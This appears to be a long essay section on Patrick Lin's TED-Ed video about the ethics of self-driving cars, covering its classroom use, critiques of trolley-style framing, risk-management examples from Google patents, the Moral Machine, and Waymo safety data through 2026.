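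The University of Colorado's *Driven by AI*, a school unit on how self-driving cars work and the ethical issues they raise, takes about five hours. Students finish by making a public service announcement or an advertisement that expresses their own view. Lin's chapter may suit university students better than his video. Estrada's (2024) *Engineering Ethics* syllabus for the New Jersey Institute of Technology lists the chapter with a paper on vehicle safety, the Moral Machine, and an essay attacking it.

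### What students learn from it

No published study appears to have measured what students learn from Lin's video. The nearest research is on longer courses. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) includes an AI class in which students looked at the Moral Machine and discussed whether a survey of public intuitions is a good guide to how cars should behave. The teachers then introduced Value Sensitive Design, in which engineers consider the values of the people a technology affects while designing it.

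*A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes a school course from which students reported large benefits. On average, they rated it 4.65 out of 5 for critical engagement with AI and 3.61 for changing their view of their options after school. They credited demanding assignments, college-style discussion and feedback, none of which a four-minute video provides unless a teacher adds them.

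A teacher with two similar classes could test how Lin's video affects the way students think about the ethics of self-driving cars. One class would watch the video while the other spent the same time learning how the cars sense and plan. A week later, both would list the ethical questions the cars raise. If the first class wrote mostly about whom to hit, and the second also wrote about speed, testing and responsibility, that would suggest the video had narrowed the subject for the first class. If the first class wrote more about who should make the decisions, and why, Lin's questions would have had their intended effect.

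## Did it spread trolley-style thinking? The criticism and the replies

Many critics think the debate about self-driving cars went wrong by treating their ethics as mainly a matter of whom to hit in a forced choice with known outcomes. Lin's video is an obvious candidate for having spread this trolley-style thinking. It never mentions the trolley problem, but both of its scenes are forced choices, so viewers could learn to think this way without hearing the term. Most of these critics criticize such thinking in general, though, so their objections apply to the video only where Lin's script does what they describe.

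### The Veritasium reply

Derek Muller, who makes the science channel Veritasium, came closest to answering the video directly. In *The Real Moral Dilemma of Self-Driving Cars*, a ten-minute video released on 19 January 2017 and sponsored by BMW, he used a clip from Lin's lesson and complained that people discuss the difficult situations these cars could get into but not how badly humans drive. More people will die if self-driving cars arrive later, because traffic accidents kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States and driver error causes 94 percent of collisions, according to *The Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Cars*, Futurism's summary of Muller's video.

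In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) estimated that the United States would have at least 12,000 fewer road deaths a year if everyone used self-driving cars, because over 40 percent of fatal crashes involve alcohol, distraction, drugs or fatigue. By that estimate, each month of delay in reaching a fully self-driving fleet would mean about 1,000 more deaths, assuming the cars don't cause new kinds of crash.

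But Lin says in his script that the cars should greatly reduce deaths, and he doesn't ask anyone to delay them until his questions are answered. Muller's argument works against him only if talking about dilemmas delays the cars' adoption. It might, since the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed were much less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law could require it to sacrifice them. Lin expected the opposite. He thought an industry that ignored ethics would invite a backlash like the campaign against military robots, and that explaining hard choices in advance would make people more forgiving.

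Muller also wrote that the technology could already save lives if more people used it. In January 2017 nobody had the crash data to show that, and the 94 percent figure doesn't show it either. *Can You Crash An Autonomous Car Ethically?* (Nusca, 2016) reports that Chris Gerdes, then chief technology officer at the US Department of Transportation, used the same figure at a dinner and added that self-driving cars shift the error from the driver to the programmer. A carmaker had paid for Muller's video, and Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, sponsored the follow-up, Veritasium's *Why You Should Want Driverless Cars On Roads Now*. The sponsorship is a reason to check Muller's premise against crash data, though it doesn't make him wrong.

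### Why not just brake?

Critics of cases like Lin's often say they would never happen, because a sensible car would slow down. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* recommends driving carefully enough to avoid such situations, or stopping quickly if they arise.

Lin replies that braking isn't always safest. On a wet road, or with a truck close behind, it may be better to steer around an obstacle, or to drive over it if it is small. Handing control to a distracted human takes too long. In the example from the dinner Nusca reported, a big rig is right behind the car when a couch falls off a truck on a Los Angeles freeway, and there is an SUV on one side and a sedan on the other.

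This rules out braking, but every added condition makes the case rarer. If a truck is tailgating the car in one in ten incidents with a falling couch, and there are vehicles on both sides in one in ten of those, 99 percent of the incidents pose no dilemma.

Something similar does happen occasionally. In 2014, a truck driver whose brakes failed on a hill in Ithaca, New York, had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. But better brakes would have been the best way to save the bartender. Gerdes made this point about self-driving cars, saying that a deeper ethical question was whether they had adequate backup systems (Fortune, 2016).

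Lin's argument doesn't depend on how often dilemmas occur. He compares thought experiments to sending spiders into space to see how microgravity affects their webs. Spiders don't live in space, but that doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the strange setting isolates the variable the researchers want to study. In the same way, the helmet case can show that minimizing harm is sometimes unfair, even if no car ever ends up between two motorcyclists.

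This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an artificial case can't teach us anything, but a weaker one to an engineer with a limited budget, who has to know how common a problem is before deciding how much work to put into it.

Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer at the University of Wyoming, accepts the trolley problem as a teaching tool but thinks nobody should expect to solve it. She predicts that if a car really needs a rule for these situations, a software team will write one with help from lawyers and actuaries, and it won't be "a triumph of ethics". She is probably right about how the rule would be written, but Lin would regard that as a reason to have the argument in public first.

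### Certain outcomes and probable ones

A self-driving car has to estimate what each choice will do, whereas in a trolley case everyone knows. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a car deciding whether to change lanes. The car estimates a 90 percent chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70 percent chance that, if so, she will run into the road, and a 98 percent chance that its blind spot is clear. The chance that a pedestrian is there and runs out is therefore 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, compared with a 2 percent chance of a vehicle in the blind spot. But whether the car should change lanes also depends on how likely each is to lead to a collision and how bad that collision would be.

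Goodall, one of the critics, had used the helmet case before Lin did, and still thinks it is useful for checking whether a proposed rule has unacceptable results. But he worries that trolley cases are easy to attack, so if the public thinks they are the whole subject, critics can use their flaws to dismiss all research on the ethics of self-driving cars.

He proposes risk management instead, which scores each action by severity times probability, like his earlier cost function. One of his examples comes from a Google patent, in which a car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving left would give it a better view but carries some small risks. These are the patent's sample figures, which may not match those in any real car:

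| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Hit from behind in the left lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Losing the current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing other sensor information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

The penalties add up to 8, so the car should move only if the better view is worth more than that. If the car will be turning right at the light, the patent adds another 50 to the penalties. Nothing in the example resembles a trolley problem, but somebody still had to decide that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle. Probabilities make the calculation more realistic, but it still depends on the value judgment Lin wants people to examine.

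Roff's objection goes further into the engineering. She expected self-driving cars to rely on a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car never knows the exact state of the road, so it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it as new sensor readings arrive. A policy then tells it which action to take for each belief. In standard notation, the best policy is the one with the highest value of

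E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything the car is uncertain about. The car makes a long sequence of decisions, whereas the bystander at the trolley switch makes only one.

A car that learns this way would need to practice trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times. Roff mentions an aerial robot that crashed more than 11,500 times while learning to navigate. Someone would also have to tell the car which outcome counted as right, and philosophers disagree about that.

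Roff cites Lin's answer from a 2017 Forbes article, "Robot Cars and Fake Ethical Dilemmas". Lin wrote that the trolley problem isolates and tests assumptions such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Showing that the software works differently doesn't refute him, because he isn't describing how it works. Roff wants people to question the engineers who choose a car's objectives, which is close to Lin's demand that programmers answer for the choices they make in advance.

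Thought experiments don't require certainty. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends point out that a philosopher could describe a switch with an 80 percent chance of diverting the trolley. They have a better objection, which is that a verdict about one case doesn't show a programmer how to train a car for every case. Training the car heavily on unavoidable crashes might make it worse at ordinary driving.

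Suppose a country's self-driving cars are involved in 5,000 deaths a year and face ten true dilemmas, and training them for these dilemmas would save one life in each. If that training also raised the other deaths by 0.5 percent, it would save ten people and kill about 25. A programmer who accepts the lesson that saving more lives is better should then leave the dilemmas out of the training, even if a car sometimes hits five people instead of one.

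This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy answers from trolley cases into cars. Lin doesn't do that in the video, because he gives no answers. But a viewer who hears that programmers must decide beforehand what the car will do may well imagine a line of code for each crash, and nothing in the video corrects that impression.

### Everyday driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich expected to discuss whose life a car should save when he joined a group of Stanford engineers. Instead, they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, he wrote in The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*. He came to think the crosswalk was the harder question. A car going faster than walking pace can't always avoid a child who runs out at the last second, so driving at any useful speed puts children at some risk. Human drivers also yield unfairly.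 In a Portland study he cites, twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross. Himmelreich writes that "algorithms become policy," because an engineer who sets the rule for yielding sets it for every car that runs the software.

Lin agrees with much of this. He told Scientific American that the core problem would arise "many times a day in the real world", though not as a dramatic crash. According to Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, he also told a reporter that some carmakers deny having an ethical problem while constantly making ethical judgments, such as which objects the car will detect and how it should react.

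A car's position in its lane is a good example. Goodall describes another Google patent, in which a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To make driving safer overall, the self-driving car moves slightly away from the truck and toward the small car. The table shows invented yearly figures for a large fleet, based on the assumption that 5 percent of crashes with trucks kill a passenger in the self-driving car and 2 percent of crashes with small cars kill someone in the small car.

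| Position in lane | Crashes with trucks | Crashes with small cars | Deaths in self-driving cars | Deaths in small cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 200 | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| Nearer the small car | 100 | 300 | 5 | 6 |

Total deaths fall from 14 to 11, but two more people die in small cars, and nobody asked for their consent. No car chose between victims, and no investigator could detect the policy from a single crash. Lin's worry about targeting applies here as much as it does to the helmeted motorcyclist, which suggests that his argument doesn't depend on a forced choice.

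There is some evidence that dramatic cases crowd out examples like this one. The Robohub writer recalled getting the "who to kill" question more than any other, from journalists, regulators and academics. One influential working group briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to fully automated vehicles. According to *Modern Variations on the Trolley Problem* (Raicu, 2016), Lin himself called the problem a great entry point for engineers who have never studied ethics, but said its fame could keep people from considering a wider range of dilemmas.

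The video deserves some of this criticism. Lin's chapter lists many other issues, including hacking, privacy, insurance and drivers who exploit robot cars' caution by cutting in front of them, but none of these are in the script. The video is only four minutes long, but one sentence about following distance or crosswalks would have shown students that the subject was broader than crashes.

### How much did the video matter?

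The framing was already popular, and a backlash had begun, when TED-Ed published the video on 8 December 2015. Basl and Behrends cite a June 2014 Forbes article headlined "When should your driverless car from Google be allowed to kill you?" Goodall cites a TechCrunch article of 23 November 2015 that called ethical algorithms a "new craze", and a Washington Post article of 1 December reporting that the head of Google's self-driving car project had played down the trolley problem.

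Within months the video also had a much bigger competitor. In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a runaway self-driving car should kill. The victims differ in number, age, sex and apparent social status, and some are cats and dogs. Scientific American reported that, with help from the YouTubers PewDiePie and jacksepticeye, the site had drawn about 2.3 million people by the end of 2017, who had judged nearly 40 million scenarios.

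That is about 17 forced choices per person. Lin's video has two scenes, so two million views would amount to about four million viewings of a dilemma, spread over years. The Moral Machine is also a purer case of trolley-style thinking, because its visitors have to pick a victim, while Lin's viewers also hear him ask who should make the decision. He defended the project as a contrived experiment that could reveal disagreements. The technology ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe called the project's assumption that outcomes are known a "fatal shortcoming".

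Other writers tend to credit the spread of trolley-style thinking to the Moral Machine, or to the cars themselves. The World Economic Forum (2017) traced the debate's rise to an October 2015 paper that Rahwan co-wrote, and then to the Moral Machine. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also largely credits the website with making the trolley problem the usual example. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, thinks the trolley problem became a meme because self-driving cars seemed to make it real, and calls it "precisely the wrong tool" for thinking about them.

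The video did leave some traces. The blog kottke.org shared it and brought up the trolley problem, which Lin had left out. Robohub reposted it on 30 December 2015, but had been covering such dilemmas since 2014. *The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* (2024), an article in the student newspaper The Phillipian, starts with five pedestrians and then describes "Patrick Lin's variation", with a huge pickup truck and a motorcyclist in a helmet. This seems to be a half-remembered mix of the video's two scenes, although the student could have found the helmet case elsewhere.

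Isolating the video's effect would take better evidence than this. A researcher could collect student essays and news articles from before and after December 2015 and count how many use details peculiar to the script, such as the car boxed in behind a truck. If volunteers finished the subtitles at different times in different languages, the researcher could also check whether trolley-style writing increased first in the languages that got them first. The researcher would also have to separate the video's effect from that of the Moral Machine, which arrived only six months later. Until someone does this, the most plausible view is that Lin's video brought an existing way of thinking to new viewers, many of them students, and that the debate would have looked much the same without it.

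### Self-driving cars on the road in 2026

Muller's premise now has much better support than it had in 2017. Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company put the difference at 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

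This is the company's own analysis, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco.

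On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there was no collision, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, Sataua reported. The cars had failed to recognize that a road was closed and to do what the police wanted. Himmelreich thinks ordinary tasks like these, which don't involve choosing victims, deserve more attention.

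Still, an overall crash rate isn't enough to answer Lin's question, because it doesn't show who is in the remaining crashes. If a fleet halved its injuries but most of the remaining victims were cyclists, the cyclists would have a fair complaint despite the lower total. To find out whether software is shifting risk in the way Goodall describes, researchers would need to compare the changes in injuries among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and occupants of small cars.
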